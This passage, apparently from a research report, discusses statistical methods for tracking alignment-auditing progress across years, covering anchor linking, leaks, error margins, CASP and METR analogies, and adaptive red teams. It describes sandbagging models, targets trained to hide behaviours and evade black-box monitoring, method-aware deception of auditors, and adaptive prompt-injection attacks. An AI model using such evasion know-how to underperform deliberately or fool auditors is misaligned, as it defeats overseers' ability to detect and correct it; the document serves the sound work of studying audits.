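| Anchor | Difficulty on first year's scale | First-year auditor's success | Difficulty on second year's scale | Second-year auditor's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 73% | −1.8 | 86% |
| B | 0 | 50% | −0.8 | 69% |
| C | 1 | 27% | 0.2 | 45% |

The anchors have not changed, but each has a difficulty 0.8 lower on the second year's scale. The organisers therefore add 0.8 to every second-year value to convert it to the first year's scale. This moves the second-year auditor from 0 to 0.8. Under the model, it should solve a first-year target of difficulty 0 in 69% of runs. The first-year auditor solved such targets in 50% of runs.

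The same constant applies to targets that only the second-year auditor has investigated. A target with a difficulty of 0.5 on the second year's scale has a difficulty of 1.3 on the first year's. The second-year auditor solves it in 38% of runs, and the model predicts that the first-year auditor would have solved it in 21%. Linking can therefore estimate how old auditors would do on new targets without running those auditors again, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the anchors and the model.

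### When an anchor leaks

Suppose someone publishes a description of anchor C between the two rounds, and the second-year auditor's model trains on it. The auditor then succeeds on C 79% of the time instead of 45%, so C gets a difficulty of −1.3 on the second year's scale. The three anchors now differ between years by 0.8, 0.8 and 2.3, an average of 1.3. The auditor therefore appears to be at 1.3, with an expected success rate of 79% on a first-year target of difficulty 0, which overstates its progress by half a unit. Every new target also appears half a unit harder than it is, which would make the red team look better.

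The organisers can compare the anchors' shifts before averaging them. C's shift of 2.3 stands out, and its size doesn't affect the median, 0.8. But real shifts are noisy. If the organisers ran each anchor 16 times a year, as AuditBench does, the gap between C's shift and the average of the other two would be about 1.5 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. With 64 runs, it would be about three times the standard error. Anchors therefore need many more runs than ordinary targets.

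An odd shift also doesn't prove that an anchor has leaked. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates each model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. About 15% of METR's tasks were public in early 2026. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons using only private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7.

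METR traced nearly all of the drop to RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks. On one of them, success rose from 0% with the previous Opus model to 100% with Opus 4.6. That looks like a leak, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other tasks of this type. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can move an estimate. If so, removing the public tasks would have hidden a real improvement.

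Organisers of an auditing series can investigate further than METR could. If a reference auditor's success on the suspicious anchor has also changed, the target or the software around it has changed. If only the new auditor does better, the organisers can ask it to name the hidden behaviour without giving it access to the target. They can also have the red team use the same recipe to make a fresh target with a similar behaviour. A more skilled auditor should do well on the fresh target too, but having read about the anchor gives no advantage there.

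Comparing anchors with each other won't reveal a leak that affects all of them. If all three became 1.5 units easier, their shifts would agree perfectly, and the organisers would confidently add 2.3 units. A second link, through a reference auditor that investigates the new targets, would reveal the discrepancy. For example, the new auditor might beat the reference auditor by 2.3 units on the anchors but by only 0.8 on the new targets. The difference could come from a leak or from years of practice on the old targets, but in both cases 2.3 units overstates progress on new ones.

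The organisers should write down their rule for dropping anchors before the round, and publish the trend with and without the dropped anchors. Otherwise they could too easily find a reason to drop any anchor that gives an unwelcome result. Keeping anchors sealed makes leaks less likely, although each use exposes them to another set of auditors.

### Floors and ceilings

Anchors also stop working when they become too easy or too hard. If an auditor fails all 16 runs on a target, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. The organisers can be 95% confident that the auditor's true success rate is below about 17%, which puts the target at least 1.6 units above the auditor's ability, but they can't tell whether the gap is two units or ten.

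Most software still reports a finite number because it penalises extreme estimates, so the number depends partly on the penalty. METR's time-horizon estimates had a related problem until March 2026, when METR removed a penalty on the steepness of its fitted curves. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It affected them more than older models because they were close to the limit of the task suite, where the data constrained their curves less.

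Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason. Few models do well on them yet, so most scores are close to zero, where a large change in ability hardly changes the score. If a red team produced a batch of targets that nobody could solve, the batch would get a high difficulty rating based on very little evidence.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She attributes its width to the task suite being nearly saturated, with few very long tasks left for the model to fail.

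Near a test's ceiling, the choice of statistical model can have odd effects. METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits each AI model's success curve with its own slope, and a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and shortened the estimated horizon.

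The Rasch model avoids this problem when the targets' difficulties are already known, because it gives every auditor the same slope. An auditor's estimated ability then depends only on how many runs succeeded, and an extra success can never lower it. METR also found that giving all its AI models one common slope predicted held-out results better than fitting a slope for each. An auditing series will usually have much less data than METR, which is another reason to start with the simpler model. The Rasch model needs an adjustment for games that auditors can win by guessing, because it assumes that the chance of success approaches zero as targets get harder.

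A run is most informative when the auditor has about an even chance of success. A run on a target that the auditor solves 95% of the time gives only about a fifth as much information about its ability. Organisers should therefore spread the anchors over a wide range of difficulty and include some that almost nobody can solve yet, because these will become useful as auditors improve and the easiest anchors lose their value. Organisers can reasonably stop relying on an anchor once current auditors succeed on it more than about 90% of the time, provided that its replacements have already been in at least one shared round.

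### When tools suit different targets

The Rasch model assumes that all auditors find the same targets hard. AuditBench shows how badly this can fail. Two of its behaviours are caring so strongly about animal welfare that the target withholds information, and deferring to users who are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the same agent with plain chat and with added summaries from Petri, the automated auditor:

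| Hidden behaviour | Plain chat | With Petri summaries | Implied change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs | −2.4 units |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs | +1.6 units |

If these were the auditors of two successive years, the agent would seem to have become much worse with animal welfare as the only anchor and much better with deference as the only anchor. Averaging the two results gives a fall of 0.4 units, which happens to match the direction of the agent's overall result. But the average describes neither behaviour, and another pair of anchors could easily have given a rise. More runs would not help, because which behaviour is harder really does depend on the auditor.

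Ho and colleagues found milder cases among AI benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their model explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. But on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things.

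An auditing series should make the same comparison between predicted and actual success rates. If auditors with a new white-box tool beat their predicted rate on document-trained targets but fall short of it on conversation-trained ones, the organisers should estimate a separate ability for each type. They can then combine the abilities using weights they chose in advance, as with the raw success rates. This requires enough anchors of each type, so a series with three types and ten anchors per type must maintain 30. If a series has only five or six anchors in total, publishing the change on each one is more honest than fitting a model.

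### How much error to expect

AuditBench's 896 audits per tool set sound like plenty. If they were independent, a success rate of 40% would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. However, there are only 14 behaviours, with 64 audits on each, and audits of the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. The effective number of independent observations is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of audits, m is the number per behaviour, and ρ is the correlation between audits of the same behaviour. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 896 / 32.5, or about 28. The margin of error is then about 18 points.

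The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but a plausible one, given how differently plain chat did on animal welfare and deference. The 3-point margin is roughly right for judging whether the same agent would get the same score again on the same targets. But people usually want a yearly score to tell them how the agent would do on other behaviours of this kind, and that requires the 18-point margin.

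Repeating the audits more often hardly helps. A single run on each of the 56 targets would give about 22 effective observations. The other 840 runs add only about five more, and even unlimited runs could not raise the total above 28. If the organisers spread the same 896 runs over 56 different behaviours, with one target each, they would have about 105 effective observations and a margin of about 9 points. A series with money to spare should therefore add new behaviours before adding more runs.

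Comparing two auditors on the same targets also helps, because a hard behaviour lowers both scores. If two auditors each succeed about 40% of the time, and each investigates a separate set of 14 behaviours, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 26 points. If they investigate the same 14, the margin falls to about 9 points when their success rates across behaviours have a correlation of 0.9, and to about 18 when the correlation is 0.5. Using the same targets therefore helps most when the auditors have similar strengths, and much less when their tools suit different targets, as with plain chat and Petri.

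METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026. When METR (2026) compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and another model, o3, had done significantly better on the old software. This difference looks like noise in GPT-4o's time horizon, which was 9.2 minutes on the old software (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes on the new (interval 2.8 to 12.4), because the intervals overlap so much. Those intervals allowed for a different choice of tasks, which was irrelevant to this comparison because the tasks were the same.

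To calculate a paired margin, the organisers take the difference between the two auditors on each behaviour and measure how much those differences vary. They can also use a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random resamples of the data. METR's version resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual attempts. The equivalent for an auditing game is to resample behaviours, then targets, then runs. Resampling only the runs would produce the misleading 3-point margin.

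The linking constant has its own error. If the new tools suit some anchors better than others, so that the true shifts vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 units, a constant estimated from three anchors is uncertain by about 0.9 units in either direction, more than the whole improvement in the worked example. Twelve anchors would halve the uncertainty to about 0.45 units, but an error of that size would still shift the estimated chance of success by about 11 percentage points for an auditor near 50%.

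These errors build up when a series links each year only to the one before. Random errors partly cancel, so after four links the uncertainty is about twice that of a single link. Errors from leaks add up in full, because a leaked anchor always looks easier. Half a unit of false progress each year would become two units after four years, enough to make an auditor that succeeds 50% of the time appear to succeed 88% of the time. Keeping a few of the original anchors in every round lets the organisers compare each year directly with the first and check the accumulated error.

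### How CASP measures difficulty

Biologists have probably dealt with this problem the longest. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a contest that has run every two years since 1994. Participants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins before the laboratory results become public. The organisers can't reuse a protein once its structure is known, so every round has new targets. Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* that this makes progress difficult to assess.

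For many years, CASP's assessors measured a target's difficulty by looking for a template, a similar protein with a known structure. A target was easier if the template covered more of it and had a more similar sequence. This measure didn't depend on how well contestants did, and it seemed to work. Assessors used it to find that progress stalled around the eleventh round and resumed in the twelfth, and Croll and colleagues used it to find that progress continued in the thirteenth.

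Better methods then made the measure obsolete. In the fourteenth round, in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 made good predictions for many proteins without a close template. According to *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, one of AlphaFold2's most useful predictions was for a protein whose best template shared only 9.8% of its sequence. For the sixteenth round, in 2024, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant relationship between having a template and prediction quality. A measure of auditing difficulty based on, say, how readily a target confesses could also become obsolete once auditors stopped relying on confessions.

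Some of CASP's other classifications depend partly on the contestants' results. *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* explains that the organisers sorted targets into easy, medium and hard using the templates and the predictors' results. That is reasonable for describing one round but circular for measuring a trend, because a target can move from hard to easy simply because predictors improved. Croll and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which CASP sometimes scores two parts of a protein as one larger unit if any group predicts how they fit together. As predictors get better, the units become larger and harder, which can hide some of the improvement.

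Yuan and colleagues instead measured difficulty with ColabFold, an automatic predictor based on AlphaFold2 that took part in both the fifteenth and sixteenth rounds. ColabFold has the same role as a reference auditor. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 64.7 to 72.2 between the two rounds, so the new targets were probably easier. Easier targets may therefore explain why the best group's average score rose from 71.6 to 77.4.

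Easy targets leave less room to beat ColabFold, so subtracting its score from the best group's would not be a fair correction. Yuan and colleagues therefore paired targets from the two rounds on which ColabFold had done about equally well. On these pairs, the best predictions averaged 80.80 in the earlier round and 81.01 in the later one, so almost all of the apparent progress disappeared. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports the same type of comparison for groups of proteins that bind together. The best score on matched targets rose from 0.67 to 0.72 out of 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. More groups also beat ColabFold in the later round, and having more good attempts tends to raise the best score.

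The matching is imperfect because ColabFold was not completely frozen. Its databases and the AlphaFold2 weights it uses were updated between rounds. If the updates improved it, a later target on which it scored 72 was harder than an earlier target with the same score, and the comparison underestimates progress. ColabFold also couldn't model proteins bound to DNA or RNA, so the comparison covers only 59 of the sixteenth round's 74 scored units. A reference auditor would likewise give no useful measure of difficulty for targets it can't investigate at all.

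### Linking benchmarks and adding harder tasks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, avoid depending on any single reference. They treat each AI model like a pupil and each benchmark like a question, and estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. They use the Rasch model but add a slope for each benchmark to account for how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Their data contain 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to make sure that the benchmarks overlap.

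The method produced a long trend, in which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The estimated abilities also closely tracked METR's time horizons, which come from a different method. This is encouraging for an auditing series, although the method is somewhat better suited to benchmarks. A benchmark usually contains hundreds of questions, so its average score is fairly stable, whereas one target with one hidden behaviour is more like a single question. Epoch AI also has so many scores that it can add old results from other organisations, even if they used different software around the models. In a small auditing series, such differences might not average out.

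METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. This measure has a meaning outside the test, doesn't depend on which AI models attempt the task, and requires no arbitrary zero. However, the times are hard to measure. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Human times would be even harder to collect for an auditing series, because each person can attempt a target only once and the time depends heavily on what access they have.

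Changes in the mix of tasks can also shift a trend, even when the units are fixed. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

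The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but they tended to be lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time therefore shortened from 165 days to 131. Progress appeared about 20% faster, mostly because the tasks were different. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. An organiser who adds whichever targets the red team finds interesting that year will probably see a similar shift in difficulty.

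METR handled the change well, because it published both sets of estimates and tested the new software separately from the new tasks. For its longest trend, it joined old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later models, and the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. This is limited reassurance, because the trend's earliest points were still the old estimates.

By November 2026 the suite needed harder tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI models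 designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

Evaluators can add longer tasks to a scale of coding tasks if enough AI models attempt both the old and the new ones. Designing a useful evaluation may need a different ability from coding, in which case one scale would not fit both kinds of task, however many anchors were used. Auditing has a similar divide between finding a behaviour that the red team has defined precisely and judging whether a model's general conduct is worrying. A series that adds targets requiring that judgement should start a separate scale for them, even though the new scale's trend line will have only one point in the first year.

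## Allowing for red teams that learn the auditors' tools

Red teams respond to the auditors, whereas exam questions and METR's tasks stay the same whoever attempts them. Once a red team knows which tools to expect, it can build targets that those tools handle badly. A single difficulty rating then no longer describes a target well, because a target that defeats one tool may be easy for an auditor with another. A new batch of targets may also be harder only because the red team has read the auditors' latest paper. A stored target, however, still gives an unchanged auditor the same chance of success every year.

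### The sandbagging game and its trial run

A red team can adapt quickly, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 game, in which auditors had to spot models that deliberately underperform, called sandbaggers. The Institute first tested its procedures in a trial game with five other models, two of them sandbaggers. The red team made only a token effort to win, and the auditors had 40 person-hours. An automated transcript search found errors in one sandbagger's work that looked plainly intentional, and the auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 91%. They put the chance at only 49% for the other sandbagger, which the red team had trained with a different method, and at no more than 30% for any benign model.

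The red team's own search of the first sandbagger's transcripts found the same giveaways, so it dropped that method for the main game. It also expected the odd habits that it trained into some models to confuse one of the white-box tools. The results were:

| | Trial game | Main game, first phase | Main game, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' time | 40 person-hours | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
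| Could auditors train the targets? | No | No | Yes |
| Models classified correctly | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The trial figure comes from applying the main game's thresholds to the trial's verdicts. In the first phase of the main game, the auditors had four times as long as in the trial but did far worse. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, and wrote that one of the actual sandbaggers was "the only model that should be deployed".

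The red team's new targets probably account for most of this drop, but other differences between the games may have contributed. Only one person was an auditor in both games, the red team had left the trial's benign models unmodified, and the two games used different sets of tests. The training method alone also doesn't determine how hard a target is to detect. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, mention another target, made with an improved version of the method that failed in the trial. They expect it to be harder to detect than the original, but it wasn't ready in time for the game.

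Taylor and colleagues warn that the two games are too small to give a detection rate, but think they are useful for exposing how methods fail. Even if the five verdicts in a phase were independent, one correct verdict would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The improvement from one correct verdict to two is also hard to attribute to training access, since the auditors also had more time. Taylor and Bloom say they would have preferred to use several teams of auditors rather than give one team more access partway through.

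Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 models correctly on average. They would also have produced a score of one or less 19% of the time, so this game is weak evidence that the auditors were worse than chance. Auditors could do worse than chance, though, because a red team that knows their tools can make the evidence point to the wrong answer. Organisers who adjust scores for guessing shouldn't assume that auditors will do at least as well as guessing.

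The rules also let the red team train its targets against the kind of black-box monitoring it expected, but not against white-box detectors. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the game, calls white-box methods "significantly more promising". Part of that advantage may come from this restriction. If a series dropped the restriction the following year, the uplift from white-box tools could shrink even though the tools were as good as before.

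### Levels of knowledge and budget

A red team that knows which auditing tools it will face is called method-aware. In February 2026 Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, found that method-aware red teaming lowered audit success in every setting they tested. An organiser therefore has to record what the red team knew, and three levels cover most cases:

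| Level | What the red team has | What the success rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | The behaviour to implant and the rules of the game | How well auditors find behaviours that nobody has tailored to their tools |
| Published tools | Also the papers and code that describe the tools | How well they do against someone who has read about the tools |
| Trial runs with feedback | Also the results of the auditors' tools on draft targets | How well they do against someone who can rehearse |

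Earlier games fall at different levels. Anthropic's saboteurs were not trained to evade the auditors, which puts that game close to the first level. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the targets not to confess, which prepares them for direct questions but not for every other tool. The main sandbagging game falls between the second and third levels, because the red team had seen one round of results and could practise against black-box methods.

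The first level is hard to achieve with people who work in the field, or with AI agents that have read its papers. The nearest substitute is to test a new tool on targets that a red team built before the tool existed. The second level changes every year as more papers come out. Organisers should therefore give the red team a dated reading list and save it so that a later red team can work from the same one.

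Feedback is worth more to a red team with time to use it. Daniels and colleagues used an AI agent as the red team and allowed it 100 evaluations per run. With 10 or 1,000 evaluations, the auditors' success rate might have been quite different. A series should report the rate at several red-team budgets, as it does for the auditors' budgets. The budget could be the number of draft targets that the red team may train, with a separate cap on trial audits. Here is an invented set of results for one unchanged auditor:

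| Red team's knowledge | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 16 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 58% | 57% |
| Published tools | 52% | 45% | 42% |
| Trial runs with feedback | 48% | 30% | 14% |

More drafts hardly help a red team that knows nothing about the tools. With feedback, the auditor's success rate is still falling steeply at 16 drafts, so its worst case is probably lower than 14%. The table also shows that the score can fall from year to year even if the auditor hasn't changed. If the red team had four drafts each year, but published tools in the first year and trial runs in the second, the score would fall from 45% to 30%.

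Filling in all nine cells every year would be expensive. A reasonable minimum is five cells: every level at the middle budget, plus the feedback level at the smallest and largest budgets.

To keep the cells comparable, the hidden behaviour has to survive the red team's revisions, because a target that no longer misbehaves is impossible to catch, and failing to catch it proves nothing. Daniels and colleagues accepted a revision only if the target kept at least 95% of its original score for the hidden behaviour. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points higher on one or more tests when given its password.

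Second, the scored audits have to be separate from the trial audits. A red team that picks the best of 16 drafts is partly picking the one where the auditors were unlucky, so the trial results make that draft look harder to audit than it is. To deal with this, Daniels and colleagues used one set of questions to choose the best revision and another to measure success.

### A cycle in which nobody improves

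Suppose auditors have time to use only one tool on each target. Tool A catches hiding style X 80% of the time and style Y 20% of the time, and tool B does the reverse. In 2026 the auditors use A, the red team uses X, and the score is 80%. The red team reads the results and switches to Y, so the 2027 score is 20%. The auditors switch to B and score 80% in 2028. The red team goes back to X in 2029, and the score falls to 20% again.

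Because the score depends only on which side moved last, the yearly scores would collapse, recover and collapse again, even though both sides have exactly the same methods as at the start.

The auditors can escape the cycle by choosing a tool at random for each target. If they use A with probability *p*, their success rates are

style X: 80% × *p* + 20% × (1 − *p*) = 20% + 60% × *p*

style Y: 20% × *p* + 80% × (1 − *p*) = 80% − 60% × *p*.

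A red team that knows *p* will choose the style that the auditors catch less often. With *p* = 0.7, for example, the auditors catch X 62% of the time and Y 38%, so the red team will choose Y. The auditors do best with *p* = 0.5, which gives 50% against both styles. This is their guaranteed success rate, the highest rate they can be sure of whichever of the listed styles the red team chooses. It stays at 50% in all four years, while the published score swings between 80% and 20%.

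The guaranteed rate can also show progress that yearly scores miss. Suppose a new tool, C, catches each style 55% of the time. Auditors who prepare for last year's style would never choose it, because either A or B catches that style 80% of the time. But C raises the guaranteed rate from 50% to 55%.

AuditBench has an example of how averages can hide this. On the animal-welfare and deference targets, the two setups look equally good, because the agent succeeded in 60% of runs with plain chat and 61% with Petri's summaries. But if a red team could choose between the two behaviours, plain chat would guarantee only 27%, its rate on deference, while Petri's summaries would guarantee 58%. Using the summaries in about 11 of every 12 audits and plain chat in the rest would guarantee 61%. These two behaviours contrast unusually strongly among the 14 in the collection, so the gap across all of them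 could be smaller.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) extend this idea to large tables of results. They treat evaluation as a game in which one player picks a mix of competitors and the other picks the hardest mix of tasks. They applied this method to published scores for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. On the hardest mix of games, the human tied with the best AI agents. They concluded that the agents had appeared to be ahead of people because the collection contained too many games that suited the agents.

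Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that the method can only consider the tasks it receives, and that a small change in the data can abruptly change which mix it picks. The guaranteed rate is steadier, because it can't move by more than two points if no entry in the table does. A series should therefore publish the rate and treat the mix as a detail.

It should also publish the list of hiding styles and the auditors' budget. If a red team invents style Z, which A and B each catch 10% of the time, the guaranteed rate drops to 10%. The drop is real, because auditors now face a style their tools rarely catch. A larger budget raises the rate. Auditors with time to run both A and B on every target would catch at least 80% of X and of Y, if the extra tool didn't distract them.

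### What cycles do to ratings

Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, seem a natural way to track two sides that both change. They are the Rasch model in different units. One Rasch unit is about 174 Elo points, so a lead of 241 points corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. Anything that breaks Elo ratings therefore also breaks the linking method that depends on the Rasch model.

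Elo ratings can't represent a cycle. In the example, A usually beats X, X beats B, B beats Y, and Y beats A. No set of four numbers can put each of these above the one it usually beats. If all four pairings occur equally often, Elo gives both tools and both styles the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, although the true rates are all 80% or 20%.

Ratings do worse still when each year's tools and targets count as new entrants, which is how a yearly series would normally treat them. Starting with tool A at zero, the ratings go as follows:

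| Year | Tool | Hiding style | Auditors' success | New entrant's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A | X | 80% | X: −241 |
| 2027 | A | Y | 20% | Y: 241 |
| 2028 | B | Y | 80% | B: 482 |
| 2029 | B | X | 20% | X: 722 |
| 2030 | A | X | 80% | A: 963 |

The auditors appear to have gained 963 points in four years, although they have gone back to the tool they started with. The ratings imply that the 2030 auditors would catch the original 2026 targets 99.9% of the time, when they would actually catch 80%, as in 2026. One round of audits on the old targets would show the error.

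The red team's reactions decide which pairings take place in an auditing series, and this can change the ratings even if organisers recognise the returning tools and styles. With only the first three years' results, B is 482 points ahead of A, but adding the fourth year's pairing makes them equal. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that a fixed schedule of matches leads to exactly one set of final ratings. But unless a single rating scale fits all the true win rates, there are always at least two schedules that lead to different final ratings.

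Near-copies of a method also distort ratings, as both Balduzzi and colleagues and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describe. If nine red teams copy style X and one uses Y, tool A succeeds on 74% of targets and tool B on 26%, so A gets a much higher rating. The guaranteed rate is still 50%, because the copies only repeat results already in the table.

Cycles occur in real competitions. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of two versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. The first AlphaGo version beat the second 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real games as generally a mixture, with some players better overall and some cycles among them. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites cycles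 in the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, but argues in its subtitle that real games are "transitive, not additive". If so, the order of the players is meaningful but the gaps between them don't add up. A meaningful order would be of little help in measuring a yearly trend, which consists of gaps added together.

Ratings can still work well when the players don't adapt to each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard on which AI models play ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. The leaderboard keeps its scale steady by anchoring it to the average rating of a group of unchanged models. As it grew from 23 models to 39, none of the unchanged models moved more than one place relative to the others.

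Even so, Plomecka and colleagues caution that a single rating assumes each model has one overall strength and depends on which models are in the pool. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings, 247 and 243, but Opus 5 was better at most of the board games and Sol was better at poker and bargaining. They publish separate results for each game, and an auditing series should likewise publish each tool's success against each hiding style.

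With that table, an organiser can test for a cycle before fitting any ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can reproduce the results exactly only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero. In the example, each step has odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39, so the total around the four-step loop is about 5.5. With 16 independent audits per pairing, the total has a standard error of about 1.25, so a cycle this strong would be obvious. A milder cycle, with rates of 60% and 40%, adds up to only 1.6, and an organiser would need closer to 100 audits per pairing to be confident of it.

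No auditing game has run for enough years to show whether red teams and auditors move in cycles. In the sandbagging game, the red team simply moved to a better method. If later games follow the same pattern, ratings will be a fair summary, but an organiser can't know this in advance.

### Whether to hold red-team knowledge fixed

Holding the red team's knowledge fixed would stop its gains from cancelling the auditors' gains in the yearly score. Human red teamers can't forget what they have learned, but organisers can freeze an AI red team as they would a reference auditor, by keeping its model, instructions, reading list and budget unchanged. If auditors then succeeded more often against new targets from that red team, the rise would be due to the auditors.

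The main problem is that a frozen red team doesn't know about new tools, so a tool that works only until someone learns to evade it would keep its high score year after year. Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, has measured a similar effect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests defences against both fixed attacks and attackers who can see the results and revise their attempts. Some defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the revised ones. These tests used a small model and a different kind of contest, so the figure doesn't carry over to audits, but a red team that can learn from its failures can likewise find ways around a tool that a frozen one would miss.

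Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) traces this assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about it in 1883. It is meant to ensure that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. The assumption also suits audits because, according to Daniels and colleagues, an AI capable of causing a catastrophe would probably know about auditing methods and be able to reason about evading them.

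Letting the red team's knowledge grow without limit could make the game harder than a real audit. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their red team could practise against the auditors, whereas a real misaligned model would probably have to evade them at the first attempt. They also tested one auditing method at a time, and expect a target's deception to be harder to keep consistent when auditors combine several. A score against such a red team could be far too pessimistic for faults that arise by accident, because nobody who had studied the tools created them.

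The history of image classifiers suggests that a field can use both standard attacks, which make defences easy to compare, and adapted attacks, which test whether a particular defence deserves trust. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), researchers showed in 2018 that several defences against manipulated images had seemed strong only because of faulty tests. By 2020, others required attacks to be adapted to each defence, and standard collections of attacks followed.

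An auditing series also needs both a frozen red team, to measure the auditors' progress, and a red team with current knowledge and feedback, to measure the current balance between auditors and red teams. Suppose that over two years the auditors' success rate rises from 45% to 65% against the frozen red team and falls from 45% to 40% against the current one. The auditors have improved, but red teams have gained even more from what they learned.

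If organisers can fund only one red team, the choice depends on the claim they want to make. For measuring a trend, the frozen red team is better, provided they also report each new tool's uplift again after a red team has practised against it. For deciding whether to release a model, the current red team is better despite the loss of comparability, because last year's knowledge is a poor guide. Even a frozen red team becomes easier to beat as auditors get used to its habits, so some of its targets have to be kept from them until the scored round.

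## Using held-out red teams and sealed targets

Organisers can keep targets from the auditors in two ways. They can have red teams make a large batch at the start of the series, seal it, and open a random sample each year. Or they can commission new targets every year from a held-out red team, whose work the auditors have not seen while developing their tools. Sealed targets suit a measure of auditor progress because they never change. A held-out red team's targets reflect what red teams can do that year, so organisers can use them to measure the current balance between red teams and auditors.

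### Opening a sealed batch in slices

Suppose four red teams make 15 targets each in 2026, and the organisers open a random batch of 12 each year from 2026 to 2030. Only luck can then make one year's batch harder than another's. If auditors find 40% of the hidden behaviours in 2026 and 65% in 2029, changes in red teaming can't explain the rise, because the same teams made all the targets in 2026.

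Luck could explain it, though. If success rates vary between targets with a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between two slices of 12 has a standard error of

35 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 14 points.

A 25-point rise is less than two standard errors. The organisers can reduce the noise by running the reference auditor on all 60 targets before sealing them. They then sort each team's 15 targets into three groups of five that the reference auditor found about equally hard, and randomly assign one target from each group to each year. If the reference auditor's results correlate at 0.7 with later auditors' results, the standard error falls to about 10 points.

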